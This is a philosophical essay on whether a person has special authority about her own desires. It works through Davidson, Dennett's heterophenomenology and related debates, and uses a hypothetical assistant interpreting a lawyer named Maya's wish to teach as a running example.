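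A hearer has to rely on clues, such as the speaker's other words, his education, his profession and what is going on around him. If Maya says that she wants to leave the bar, her friend has to work out whether she means the legal profession or the place where they are drinking. The friend will probably do this without noticing, but Davidson points out that the inference would be difficult if spelled out, and the friend could get it wrong. Maya may struggle to put what she said more clearly, but she doesn't have to guess which bar she meant.

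Davidson then imagines a speaker and a hearer who share no language and have to learn to communicate. The best the speaker can do is use the same sounds consistently for things he thinks the hearer will notice. If he makes a certain sound whenever he sees the moon, and only then, the sound probably means that the moon is there. He can't be misusing the word, because this "language" has no other hearers. Unless he is so erratic that nobody could interpret him, his words generally mean what he intends them to mean. Davidson concludes that an interpreter has to presume that a speaker usually knows what he means.

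Philosophers disagree about which part of this argument is supposed to explain authority. Davidson remarks that the best he can do is say that his sentence "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy, whereas a hearer can't assume that repeating the sentence will give its meaning. Many commentators have taken this remark to be the explanation. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Self-Knowledge*, argues that it can't be. Someone who knows no Spanish can correctly say that by "Está lloviendo" she means *está lloviendo*, without knowing what the sentence means. The character Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" and knows that she means a nice arrangement of epithets, but she would misstate her meaning if she repeated her own words. On Hossein Khani's reading, the real explanation is transcendental, meaning that it appeals to what makes interpretation possible at all,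 because there would be nothing to interpret if speakers didn't generally know what they meant.

### Mistakes and unconscious desires

Davidson thinks a person can be mistaken about having a desire, because a desire is a disposition that shows itself in various ways over time. Other people's evidence can therefore overturn what she says. He admits that he sometimes learns what he believes by noticing what he says and does. He also recalls a little girl who, when told to be sure of her meaning before she spoke, asked how she could know what she thought until she saw what she said. But he thinks such cases can't be standard, and that a speaker's word has a special weight even when there is good reason to doubt her.

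Some people have thought that Freud refuted first-person authority, since a psychoanalyst may know a patient's wishes better than the patient does. Davidson accepts that people have no direct authority over their unconscious desires, and he thinks this is the main thing that distinguishes those desires from others. But he adds that psychoanalysts often regard a patient's recovery of authority as the only solid evidence that the desire was there all along. To recover it, the patient has to become able to say what she wants without inferring it from her behaviour or from what the analyst has told her.

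Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, describes a patient who hasn't reached this point. If he takes his psychiatrist's word that he wants to kill his father, he knows about the desire only as he might know from his dentist that he has gum disease. By this standard, Maya would confirm the assistant's theory that she mainly wants security only if she came to see this for herself, without relying on its charts. Even then, the evidence might be less solid than Davidson suggests, because a persuasive therapist or assistant could perhaps make someone feel sure of a desire she never had.

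### Wanting water on Twin Earth

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson takes up a different threat to authority. What people think depends partly on things outside them that they may not know about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where a different substance looks just like water. A woman on Earth and her exact physical double on Twin Earth have each learned the word "water" from the liquid around them. When they both say they want a glass of water, they want different things. If neither could tell the two liquids apart, it seems that neither knows what she wants.

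Davidson accepts that surroundings matter in this way. He even claims that if lightning turned a dead tree into an exact copy of him, the copy would at first mean nothing by its words, because it wouldn't have learned them. But he denies that the two women are ignorant of their own minds. If we ask the woman on Earth what she wants, she will say "water", and by that word she means water. Her double will also say "water", but she means the other liquid. So both answer correctly.

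Davidson holds that the women know their desires without examining anything inside themselves. The liquid from which the woman on Earth learned the word "water" determines both what her word means and what her thoughts are about, so she can put her desire into words without first checking what the liquid is. On his view, wanting water doesn't consist in having an object before the mind and recognizing all its features. If the women knew their desires by examining something inside themselves, they would have the same difficulty as a doctor who sees only a patient's skin. The doctor can't tell sunburn from an identical burn with another cause, even though a sunburn is a condition of the skin.

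Tyler Burge went further than Putnam and argued that a speaker's words mean what they mean in her community even if she only half understands them. Davidson rejects this because he thinks it would seriously damage first-person authority. He had once believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. If he and a better-informed friend had both said "Carl has arthritis", Burge would have counted them as sharing a belief. Davidson thinks their thoughts would have differed somewhat, so a careful reporter would have mentioned what Davidson took arthritis to be.

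If Davidson is right, an assistant that knows how most people use the word "teach" doesn't yet know what Maya wants. Nor can it show that she doesn't know what she wants by knowing more about schools than she does. It might know that teachers spend many evenings marking, and that Maya hates paperwork. This would be a reason to expect her to be disappointed if she got what she wanted, but not to think that she wanted something else.

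### From belief to desire

Davidson says desires are as clear a case of first-person authority as beliefs, but the Wagner example is about a belief. There are two ways to adapt it to Maya's desire, and neither gives her all the authority she seems to have.

Suppose Maya says "I want to teach". She and her hearer both know that she holds this sentence true, and we can presume that she knows what it means. But as with the man who says he wants rain, this establishes only what she believes about her desires. The problem doesn't arise with "Wagner died happy", because the attitude in question is the belief that the speaker expresses.

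The other way is to start with the sentence "I teach" and replace holding a sentence true with wanting it to be true, as Davidson's unified theory of belief, desire and meaning would allow. Maya and her hearer both know that she wants this sentence to be true, but only Maya can be presumed to know what it means. So only Maya can be presumed to know what she wants. This parallels the original argument much more closely, and it does explain some cases. The assistant might find that Maya was miserable whenever she had to train junior lawyers, and conclude that she doesn't want to teach. If by "teach" she meant reading novels with fifteen-year-olds, the assistant has misunderstood her and should defer to her about what she meant.

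But this version assumes that Maya wants "I teach" to be true. An assistant could understand the sentence, and know exactly which pupils and novels she has in mind, yet still think that she doesn't want to teach them, or wants to much less than she says. Davidson's argument gives her no advantage in knowing what she wants, because he supposed that the speaker and the hearer were equally well informed about that.

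Davidson says that there must be an asymmetry in how the speaker and hearer know which sentences the speaker holds true, but he leaves it out of his explanation because using it would be circular. Fricke, in *Davidson y la autoridad de la primera persona*, objects that the explanation is then incomplete. He imagines a Mexican who says that there is a tamale seller behind his house. A Spaniard who has never heard of tamales has to work out what the man believes, and Davidson's account fits this case well. Another Mexican would understand at once, but the speaker would still have authority about his own belief. The speaker would also know better than anyone else whether he was lying, however well they understood the sentence.

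Ludwig makes a similar point by imagining a twin brother who grew up with him, spends most of his time with him and understands his way of speaking almost perfectly. If authority came only from knowing what one's words mean, the twin should know Ludwig's thoughts nearly as well as Ludwig does. But the twin does not know most of what Ludwig is thinking, and when Ludwig does say something, the twin has to judge whether he is sincere. After reading ten years of Maya's messages, her assistant may be more like this twin than like the stranger in Davidson's example. The better it understands her language, the less Davidson's argument supports taking her word over the assistant's.

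Ludwig also argues that nobody could learn about all their own beliefs in the way the Wagner argument suggests. Someone who knows that they hold a sentence true already knows one of their beliefs. The same goes for desires. If Maya knows that she wants "I teach" to be true, she already knows something about what she wants.

The gap also makes it hard to accept Davidson's remark that people never lose their special claim to be right about their attitudes. Suppose that every January for the last five years, Maya has said she wants to learn the piano, and every March she has admitted that she only liked the idea of being a pianist. She knew what she meant each time, so her authority about her words is intact. But her friends now have reason to doubt her judgment about her own desires.

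### Could someone be wrong about most of what she wants?

Hossein Khani believes that Davidson's argument, as he reads it, can also explain how speakers know which sentences they hold true. If Maya had to interpret herself to know what she meant, she would have to interpret her interpretation, and so on without end. She could never settle on a meaning, and an interpreter would have no reason to treat her as a rational agent. He concludes that interpretation is possible only if speakers know what they mean and believe without interpreting themselves. If the argument also covered desires, it would close the gap, because hearers would have to presume that Maya knows which sentences she wants to be true.

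Ludwig replies that this kind of argument gets the order of explanation wrong. One has to assume that one has a hand in order to make a fist, but this doesn't explain why one has a hand. Similarly, an interpreter may have to assume that speakers know what they mean, but that isn't why speakers know it. The objection is good if Davidson wanted to explain how people come to know their own minds, but it has less force if he wanted to explain only why hearers should presume that speakers are right. He moves between these two aims. A hearer who had to presume that Maya knows what she wants could answer the assistant, even if nobody could say how Maya knows it.

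But it isn't clear that hearers have to presume this. Fricke points out that children talk about the world before they talk about their own beliefs, and that adults can interpret them even then. He also notes that people with no medical training are often wrong about what causes their illnesses, but the rest of what they say is still intelligible. In his view, someone could be just as unreliable about her own attitudes and still be interpretable. We could understand everything Maya says about schools, contracts and the weather even if many of her statements about what she wants were false.

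There does seem to be a limit to this. If a woman said she wanted tea whenever she went to some trouble to get coffee, and said she wanted to sit down whenever she got up, we would suspect she meant something else by "want", or by "tea" and "sit down". Ludwig makes the related point that when someone's actions become too incoherent, we conclude that she isn't a rational agent, rather than that she doesn't know her own mind. So an interpreter probably has to presume that Maya is right about most of her everyday desires, which she acts on many times a day. But she could be right about all of these and wrong about wanting to change careers, which she might act on once in her life or never.

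In a 2005 book, Lepore and Ludwig used first-person authority to argue against Davidson's whole theory of interpretation. If the evidence available to a radical interpreter settles what someone thinks, they argued, it is hard to see how she could know her own thoughts without using that evidence. In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross (2012) replies that they haven't shown that the two conflict. The evidence may settle what Maya wants even if she doesn't rely on it to know what she wants. Gross allows that Davidson may have failed to explain why people have first-person authority. But if Davidson's theory is true, an accurate self-ascription can't conflict with what a radical interpreter would find, and Gross argues that first-person authority gives us no reason to think that it could.

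Gross doesn't think insincere statements cause trouble either, because Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, and so knows when she is lying. But Maya's assistant has to work out what she thinks from ten years of messages, in many of which she tells clients that she is delighted to join a call. Gross's defence also gives us no way to decide whether to believe Maya or the assistant when they disagree, because on Davidson's theory an ideal interpreter would agree with whichever of them is right about what she wants.

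Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, asks why people's opinions about what they mean match other people's interpretations, when they don't form these opinions by interpreting themselves. Gross's defence leaves this question open, and Smith thinks Davidson can't answer it without saying more about the speaker's own experience. He suggests that a child and a parent fix the meaning of a word together while attending to the same object, so that what the child comes to mean by the word depends on what the parent means by it.

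One could try to extend this to desire, at least in simple cases. A parent who sees a child reaching for a biscuit might say "You want the biscuit", and the child might learn to say "I want" in the situations where other people would say that she wants something. This could explain why her early statements about her desires match her behaviour. But this explanation would need much more detail to show how Maya knows that she wants a teaching job, since there is no such job within reach and nobody beside her to notice that she wants one.

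Ludwig doubts that philosophers will ever explain this kind of knowledge. He thinks that knowing one's own mind without relying on evidence is part of being a rational agent, and that we can use this fact to explain other things but can't find anything deeper that explains it. If he is right, an assistant that treats Maya as a rational agent has to assume that she knows a great deal about what she wants. It could still ask whether teaching is one of the exceptions.

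## What does Dennett's heterophenomenology leave to the subject?

Dennett devised heterophenomenology as a method for studying how things seem to someone else without assuming that the person's statements are true or that they are false. When Maya says she wants to teach, the investigator treats her statement as evidence of how things seem to her and leaves open whether she does want to teach. Dennett was writing chiefly about conscious experience, such as what people see, feel and imagine, so applying his method to desires goes beyond what he said.

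### Taking notes in a burning building

In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) imagines that someone bursts into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire. He writes down that the subject believes the building is on fire instead of running for the door. When she insists, he asks her what it is like to think so. He carefully records what she believes without accepting it as true, and he admits that this sort of reserve can be creepy.

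An experiment makes this reserve easier to understand. In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings. The subjects pressed one button if both drawings showed the same object from different angles, and another if they showed different objects. Most said they solved the problem by imagining one of the objects turning. The time they took grew steadily with the angle between the drawings, and practised subjects needed about one second for every 60 degrees. One would expect this steady growth if they really were rotating an image. But Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon offered other explanations for the timings. Psychologists were still arguing about it when Dennett wrote, more than thirty years later, though they could all agree that it *seemed* to the subjects that they were rotating images.

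Dennett distinguishes four levels at which an investigator might look for data. The table applies them to this experiment and to Maya, though the column on Maya is not Dennett's.

| Level | Rotation experiment | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | The subject makes some sounds or presses a button | Maya makes the sounds "I want to teach" |
| Judgement expressed | She says that she is rotating an image | She says that she wants to teach |
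| Belief | She believes that she is rotating an image | She believes that she wants to teach |
| The thing itself | Her experience while she solves the problem | Her desire to teach, if she has one |

In heterophenomenology, the investigator interprets the subject's utterances as judgements and works out which beliefs they express. He stops once he has a catalogue of what she believes about her own experience. The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that a theory of consciousness must explain people's experiences, not merely what they say about them. Dennett replies that going beyond the subject's beliefs would yield no more usable data. If she has experiences that she doesn't believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as to everyone else. If she believes she has experiences that she doesn't have, the investigator has only her belief to explain.

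Dennett's reason for stopping at beliefs is weaker when applied to desire. If Maya has a desire that she doesn't believe she has, other people may be able to see it in what she does. An investigator who recorded only her beliefs about her desires would miss this evidence. But the other half of Dennett's reply still applies. If Maya wrongly believes that she wants to teach, something has led her to believe it, and an investigator who just dismissed her statement would have failed to explain what.

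Dennett wants investigators to give up their neutrality eventually. In some experiments, psychologists flash a word on a screen and cover it so quickly that people say they saw no word. Yet those shown "scared" are more likely to complete "fri" as "fright", while those shown "cold" are more likely to write "frigid". They may have consciously seen the word and instantly forgotten it, or they may have taken it in unconsciously. The subjects can't tell which, but Dennett thinks that a good theory might enable scientists to find out, and the subjects would then learn from them whether they had been conscious of the word. Maya might similarly learn from someone else's theory that she had wanted to go into the piano shop on her way to the station.

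### The novelist and the witness

In return for this neutrality, Dennett gives subjects "total, dictatorial authority" over the account of how it seems to them, but no authority about what is happening inside them (*Consciousness Explained*, 1991). He compares them to novelists. Nobody asks how Arthur Conan Doyle found out the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair, or suspects that he got it wrong. In the same way, the investigator doesn't ask how a subject knows what she says about her experience. If she says that part of it is impossible to describe, the investigator records that too.

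Conan Doyle can't be wrong about the chair because the chair is fictional. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, objects that Dennett also thinks people are often wrong about their experience. For example, many people believe they see everything in front of them in sharp detail, even at the edges of their vision, and Dennett argues that they don't. They couldn't be mistaken about this if they were writing fiction, so Schwitzgebel would rather compare them to witnesses in court. A witness has the final word on what her testimony is, but she may have made it up. He calls this kind of authority "paltry" because it doesn't imply that she knows anything about the events.

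Dennett had also suggested that reports of experience may be incorrigible, meaning that nobody could correct them even if they were wrong. Schwitzgebel imagines that only one person has ever visited a certain island, and that she describes the inside of a flower that grows there. She is clearly the best authority on it, but botanists could still reasonably correct her, however much she protested, if they knew that every similar flower on the nearby islands differs from her description in one feature, that this feature hardly varies between species, and that amateurs easily misperceive it. Similarly, only Maya has ever had her desires, but someone who had known hundreds of restless lawyers might be able to correct her about them.

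Dennett replied in 2007 that people have dictatorial authority only over the metaphors in which they unwittingly describe their experience. In *Flexible Pluralism about Others' Interpretation of Your Philosophical Work* (2024), Schwitzgebel recalls that this didn't satisfy him, because describing the Sun as an all-penetrating eye wouldn't show that he knew anything about the Sun. When they met in 2007, he suggested to Dennett that "seems" can refer either to a person's judgement about her experience, on which her word is almost beyond challenge, or to the experience behind that judgement, on which she has no special authority. Dennett welcomed this interpretation in person and by email. Schwitzgebel later met other philosophers who had put different interpretations to Dennett and also thought he had agreed.

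In *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology*, Gualtiero Piccinini asks whether the authority that remains is trivial. A man who says that the Democrats will lose may be wrong, but if he says only that it seems to him that they will lose, the election result can't prove him wrong. Adding "it seems to me" protects a statement on any subject in this way. In reply, Schwitzgebel agrees that this sort of authority has nothing in particular to do with consciousness.

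That makes the authority easy to extend to desires, but also much less valuable to Maya. She has the final word on whether it seems to her that she wants to teach, but her colleague has the same authority over whether it seems to him that she does. If her authority amounts only to this, she has no more authority than he does about what she wants.

### What Maya gains

On this extension of Dennett's method, Maya's saying "I want to teach" is good evidence that she believes she wants to teach. To judge whether she really wants to, an interpreter adopts the intentional stance and considers all her behavior, including what she says.

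This arrangement does give Maya some protection. The investigator has to record her account as she would give it, and ask her if he isn't sure what she means. An assistant that followed the method couldn't record "I want to teach" as "wants shorter hours" just because that suited its model of her. Her belief that she wants to teach also matters, even if it is false. Because of it she will read job advertisements, talk to her friends about schools and perhaps hand in her notice, and nobody could understand why without knowing what she believed.

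But she doesn't get first-person authority, because heterophenomenology suspends the presumption that she is right. In an email debate with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Dennett (2001) accepts that his method isn't the normal way to treat other people's beliefs. Normally we presume that what people tell us is true, and we argue with them if we have evidence against it. An anthropologist who asks villagers which plants cure which illnesses does neither at first, because he only wants to find out what they believe. An assistant that told Maya she was wrong about teaching would at least be treating her as someone to argue with.

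Dennett's rules for the intentional stance may help Maya more, since an interpreter who follows them assumes that people believe the truths that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn. What Maya wants certainly matters to her, and she has had all of her own experience to learn it from. So if an interpreter finds that she believes she wants to teach, he should probably presume she is right, and look for a special explanation if she seems to be wrong. Dennett doesn't draw this conclusion in his account of heterophenomenology, but it seems to follow from his rules. But the presumption is only as strong as the assumption that Maya's experience has shown her what she wants. Her assistant could reply that some of the relevant facts are visible only in ten years of records that she has never read through.

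### Do scientists believe their subjects?

Dennett claims that heterophenomenology is just a name for what scientists already do. Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, denies this, because scientists who study consciousness regularly rely on their subjects' reports. In the emails, he gives the example of blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage respond to things in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing. The condition is interesting only if they really see nothing there, and scientists believe this because the patients say so.

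Dennett answers that the researchers don't simply trust these patients. They check for brain damage, and they would lose interest if they decided the patients were pretending or had hysterical blindness. Goldman replies that people also check what they see and remember, but nobody would call them agnostic about sight and memory. He then asks whether researchers give a patient's report some credence at the outset. Dennett says that of course they do, or they wouldn't bother to investigate it.

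Dennett thinks this is consistent with a kind of agnosticism, and in one sense it is, since the police may follow up an anonymous tip they think is probably false. But once researchers have ruled out pretence and hysteria, they conclude that the patient doesn't see anything there, not merely that he believes he doesn't. The mental rotation experiments don't settle the matter in Dennett's favour either. He argues that psychologists would never have needed them if they had trusted their subjects, but they might have trusted their subjects and still wanted better evidence.

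Goldman doesn't think scientists should believe everything people say about their minds. Nobody would ask a subject how she parses a sentence or retrieves a memory. He admits he has no precise way to separate the questions people can answer by introspection from those they can't. A machine that followed his rule would therefore need a way to tell which kind of question it had asked. It could presumably rely on Maya when she said she wanted a cup of tea. It is less clear whether it could rely on her when she said she wanted to teach more than she wanted security, because she may never have had to choose between the two.

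### Believing people unless there is reason not to

David Chalmers and the psychologist Max Velmans defend a rule that would be more generous to Maya. Velmans calls it critical phenomenology. In a passage Dennett quotes, Chalmers describes it as accepting what people say about their experience unless there are specific reasons to doubt it. Dennett challenged them both to describe an experiment that this rule would allow and his own would forbid. Chalmers replied that both rules allow the same experiments but differ in how scientists should interpret the results. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology: A Dialogue with Dan Dennett* (2001), Velmans challenged Dennett to name an experiment that critical phenomenology would forbid, and by Velmans's account, Dennett couldn't.

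Dennett concludes that the two sides disagree only about style or emphasis. This may be true in a laboratory, where a scientist can run another experiment before deciding what to believe. It is less plausible for a machine that has to respond to what someone tells it. If Maya says that she wants to apply for a teaching post and the deadline is midnight, a machine that follows critical phenomenology will believe her unless it has a specific reason for doubt. A machine that strictly follows heterophenomenology will note that she believes she wants to apply, but it will need another rule to decide before midnight whether she does.

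Critical phenomenology leaves open how strong a reason for doubt has to be, so it doesn't guarantee that the machine will believe Maya. The machine might treat its prediction that she will refuse every teaching post as reason enough. But it would at least have to give a reason, whereas Dennett's rule would let it decline to believe her without one.

Dennett has a good argument for being less trusting. Experimenters and their subjects can unwittingly encourage each other in beliefs that fail a proper test. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to cues that his questioners didn't know they were giving. An assistant that believed Maya might send her a teaching advertisement every morning and ask her every evening how the search was going. After a few months she might be surer than ever that she wanted to teach, and the assistant would have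 helped produce the evidence it relied on.

Velmans also doubts that Dennett is as neutral as he claims. Dennett denies that experiences have the special private qualities philosophers call qualia, such as the hurtfulness of a pain. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans asks how aspirin could remove a pain if the pain were just a false belief. Dennett had already told him that he doubts a theory about the nature of experience, not experience itself. Someone can deny that evil spirits cause tuberculosis without denying that people have tuberculosis. An interpretivist could similarly say that Maya may be wrong to think of her desire as a sort of inner glow but right that she wants to teach.

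In 2007 Dennett added that deciding whether someone's report was true can take a judgement call. If a shaman says that demons have entered his patient, and the demons turn out to be bacteria, one could say that he was right after all or that he was wrong. Suppose it turned out that Maya loves explaining difficult things to people who want to understand them, but would hate being in charge of a classroom. One could say that she was right about wanting to teach, or that she had misdescribed what she wanted.

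### Can an investigator leave himself out?

Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, also accuses Dennett of giving up his neutrality. Dennett starts by leaving open whether a conscious person differs in any way from a zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing. He ends by saying that there is no difference. Zahavi thinks Dennett was committed to this conclusion from the start, since the mere possibility of error wouldn't justify neutrality about whether people have experiences. Mammograms are sometimes wrong, but doctors don't therefore stay neutral about whether breast cancer exists.

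Dennett would say that he is neutral only about what experience is, not about whether it exists. But the comparison with mammograms is useful even if it is unfair to him. A doctor who knows that a test is sometimes wrong finds out how often, and in which patients, rather than ignoring the result. A machine could do the same with people's statements about their desires, which are also sometimes wrong. If it found that Maya is nearly always right about what she wants for dinner, but seldom right when she says each January that she wants to learn the piano, it could give those statements different weights instead of treating them all as open questions.

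Zahavi's deeper objection is that nobody can observe other people's minds from a purely third-person point of view. Scientists have to rely on their own experience to understand what their subjects are talking about, and he doubts that investigators who couldn't do so would ever ascribe mental states to anyone. Vallor (2008) similarly argues in *The Fantasy of Third-Person Science* that the science Dennett hopes for would depend on the evidence he treats as fiction. Velmans points out that psychologists usually try an experiment on themselves before trying it on anyone else. Dennett doesn't object to this, but he thinks it becomes science only when they repeat the experiment on other people. That requirement is hard to apply to Maya, who can't check whether she wants to teach by finding out whether other people want to.

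Dennett replied to Zahavi in the same issue of the journal that he couldn't see how Zahavi's approach differed from his own. He had given a better answer in 2003 to the claim that investigators need to have had experiences like those of their subjects. He asked whether this means that men can't study women's consciousness, or that people with no ear for music can't study that of musicians. He suggested letting them try and seeing whether they do worse than the experts. One could test a machine the same way, by comparing its interpretations of what people say they want with those of human interpreters. If the machine did just as well, Zahavi could still say that it was drawing on the experience of the people it had learned words like "want" from. If it did worse, it would have a good reason to ask Maya what she meant before deciding that she was wrong.

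## What if two interpretations of a person fit equally well?

Asking Maya what she means will often show which of two interpretations is right. But an interpreter might learn everything there is to know about her, including her answers to every question, and still have two interpretations that fit equally well. Davidson accepted that this happens and argued that it does not reduce Maya's authority about what she wants. Dennett thought that the interpretations could disagree more deeply than Davidson allowed.

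### Missing evidence and indeterminacy

The assistant's records don't show whether Maya would refuse teaching posts because she prefers security or because she expects to be bad at teaching. So far this is only a case of missing evidence, which a trial lesson might supply.

Interpretation is indeterminate when two interpretations fit all possible evidence equally well and no further fact makes one of them right. Davidson took this idea from Quine, who distinguished it from the problem that several scientific theories can fit the same observations. On Davidson's account, rival scientific theories contradict each other, so they can't all be true, but two equally good interpretations of a person don't contradict each other, even if they seem to.

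Whether two interpretations are tied depends on what counts as possible evidence. Davidson allowed only what an observer could see without instruments. Gross suggests that instruments might break some ties. When a man says "I need a drink" after a bad day, he probably means alcohol. The word "drink" may have a second, narrower meaning, or it may have only the broad one and his hearers work out the rest. If everything people said and did fitted both accounts, recordings of their brain activity might still give us reason to prefer one, because a characteristic dip after about 400 milliseconds is a sign of extra effort to understand words. But Gross thinks it far from obvious that such recordings could settle the cases Davidson had in mind.

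### Pounds, kilograms and Rome

Davidson compares attributing attitudes to weighing things. A box that weighs ten pounds also weighs about four and a half kilograms, and nobody concludes that its weight is unreal. People use the numbers to keep track of how the box compares with other things, and the numbers aren't in the box itself. Either scale will do, because if one box is twice as heavy as another, its number will be twice as large on both.

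Maya's friends have to use their own sentences to say what she wants, and Davidson thinks these sentences play the role that numbers play in measuring weight. A friend who says that Maya wants to teach is using a sentence to show how her desire is related to her other attitudes and to the world, not to name an object in her mind. A different sentence might show this equally well.

His main example is the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". An interpreter would normally take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to Italian cities. But he could instead take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The sentence would be true in the same circumstances. If he reinterprets the rest of the language to match, no evidence will count against this scheme, because people use whole sentences to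 communicate and every sentence keeps its truth conditions.

Desires can be reinterpreted in the same way. If Maya says she wants to move to Rome, the strange interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to a patch of sea 100 miles to the south, but he also takes "move to" to mean moving to the place 100 miles north of the one named. So he and the ordinary interpreter agree about what would satisfy her. Each has to keep to one scheme, because someone who combined the strange reading of "Rome" with the ordinary reading of "move to" would conclude that Maya wanted to live in the sea.

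Davidson accepts that Maya knows she means Rome and not somewhere 100 miles away. She never confuses the two places, and she wouldn't use "Rome" and "the area 100 miles south of Rome" interchangeably. But the strange interpreter doesn't confuse them either, since he shifts both phrases by the same distance, so her knowledge doesn't favour one interpreter over the other. Davidson says of such a speaker that "there is nothing more for him to know". Both interpreters are describing the same state of mind, so Maya doesn't lack any knowledge if she can't say which of them is right.

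### When the interpretations disagree about what is true

The Rome example is easy to accept because the two interpreters never disagree about whether a sentence is true. Davidson also gives an example in which they do. He often called things green that other people called blue. Perhaps he was wrong about their colour, or perhaps he used "green" and "blue" a little differently from everyone else. An interpreter could defend either account by adjusting the meanings and beliefs they attributed to Davidson elsewhere. Some of his statements about colours were false on one account and true on the other, but on both he knew what he thought about the colours.

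This defence is harder to apply to desires. Suppose Maya says she wants a quiet life, but fills her evenings with noisy dinners. Perhaps she is wrong about what she wants, or perhaps by "quiet" she means something like "free of clients". Davidson's disputed statement was about the colour of an object, so he knew his own mind whichever account was right. But Maya's statement is about her own desire, so if both accounts of her fit equally well, it would be indeterminate whether she was right about what she wanted.

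Davidson could use Gross's point that an interpreter has to presume that people's statements about their own minds are true. An account on which Maya is wrong about what she wants therefore starts at a disadvantage. It could fit as well as the other account only if it made better sense of something else, such as the way she uses "quiet" when she complains about her neighbours.

### Is interpretation like measurement?

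The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that two theories of someone's language can't both be true if they disagree about which sentences are true. Gross illustrates this with the made-up word "gavagai". Suppose one theory implies that "Alpha is a gavagai" is true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit, and another implies that it is true if and only if Alpha is a squirrel. Anyone who accepts both must conclude that Alpha is a rabbit if and only if Alpha is a squirrel, which is false. Saying that the temperature is both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius doesn't lead to a false conclusion like this.

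Davidson replied that a theory of truth is always about some particular language, just as a temperature reading is always on some particular scale. The two theories assign the speaker's words to different languages, and he thought that no language was uniquely hers. Lepore and Ludwig answered that her language would then be identical to two languages that differ from each other. Gross thinks this misses Davidson's point, since if Davidson is right, there is no such thing as *her* language.

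Piers Rawling, a former student of Davidson's, raised a different problem in comments to the Florida Philosophical Association in 2006. When people switch from feet to metres, they are still measuring the same objects, and the longer of two objects still gets the larger number. Rawling asks what stays the same when people switch interpretations. It can't be the person's attitudes, because a belief that it is raining on one interpretation may be a different belief on another. Even the number of attitudes may change. An interpreter who takes a hand movement to be a signal has to attribute a whole set of beliefs and intentions to explain it, while another may take it to be just a scratch.

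Rawling concludes that only dispositions to move one's body in certain circumstances stay the same across equally good interpretations. Attitudes then seem to be convenient inventions, and nobody really believes or wants anything. Davidson can't accept this, since his principle of charity requires the people he interprets to have beliefs, most of them true. Rawling suggests that interpretivists could avoid the problem by showing that interpretation is much less indeterminate than Davidson thought.

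His example supports that suggestion. Someone who is signalling will usually stop when she learns that nobody can see her, but someone scratching an itch won't. So an interpreter who knew what she would do in other circumstances could probably tell the two apart. Davidson could also say that the person stays the same, as the box does when we switch from pounds to kilograms. He denies that desires are objects inside people, so he doesn't have to find the same object under each interpretation. But he still has to explain which facts about the person all good interpretations share. If they agreed only about how her body would move, Rawling would be right.

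Davidson recognizes another difference between interpretation and measurement. Two people can agree on what the numbers mean before they weigh anything, but they can't agree on what their sentences mean before they start interpreting, because they would have to interpret each other to reach the agreement. He doesn't think this makes interpretation subjective. In his view, people get the idea of an objective truth from communicating with one another, so if judgements about other minds weren't objective, no judgements would be.

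### Brown and Jones on Ella

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) rejects the comparison with temperature scales because he thinks equally good interpreters can disagree about something important. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella and agree about most, but not all, of what she believes and wants. Each simplifies her, as any interpreter must, and treats whatever doesn't fit his picture as noise.

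Brown and Jones then bet on what Ella will do. When they bet differently, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does. Dennett supposes that they do about equally well in the long run, and that neither can learn from his losses how to improve. Brown might correctly predict that Ella will kill herself when Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett denies that this would show that Brown understood her better, because Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order the lobster.

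Dennett thinks some interpretations are better than others. If Jones had to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, he would be refuted. But two interpretations could both predict well for years and still differ on crucial cases. Then there would be two real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and an observer could choose between them only on practical grounds.

More evidence might settle the disagreement between Brown and Jones. Dennett admits that in Ella's last moments the evidence would come to support Brown's interpretation, and that someone who had examined her in enough physical detail might have predicted what she would do. But he says that such a person would no longer be predicting her actions from her beliefs and desires. This answer is less convincing if the ideal interpreter also knows what Ella would say and do in other circumstances. Those facts might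 show, without anyone examining her brain, that Jones had misunderstood her.

Davidson replies that the bets are something of a distraction. An interpreter can't predict what Ella will do from her attitudes without a theory of how people with such attitudes behave, so two interpreters who agreed completely about what she wanted could still bet differently. That is true, but Brown and Jones also disagree about what she wants. Davidson's more important objection is that Dennett has given no reason to think their disagreement is impossible to settle.

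### A tie with numbers

Jeffrey's decision theory, on which Davidson based his own method, provides an exact example. Let P stand for the probability a person gives a sentence and V for its desirability to her, with a sentence that is certain to be true again at 0. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a person's preferences usually fit many different combinations of these numbers. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, shows that anyone who has one combination can get the others by making two replacements:

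> P becomes P(*c*V + 1)
>
> V becomes *a*V/(*c*V + 1)

Here *a* must be positive, and *c* must be small enough that *c*V + 1 is positive for every sentence. The new desirabilities then rank all sentences in the same order as the old ones. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because a sentence's negation loses whatever probability the sentence gains.

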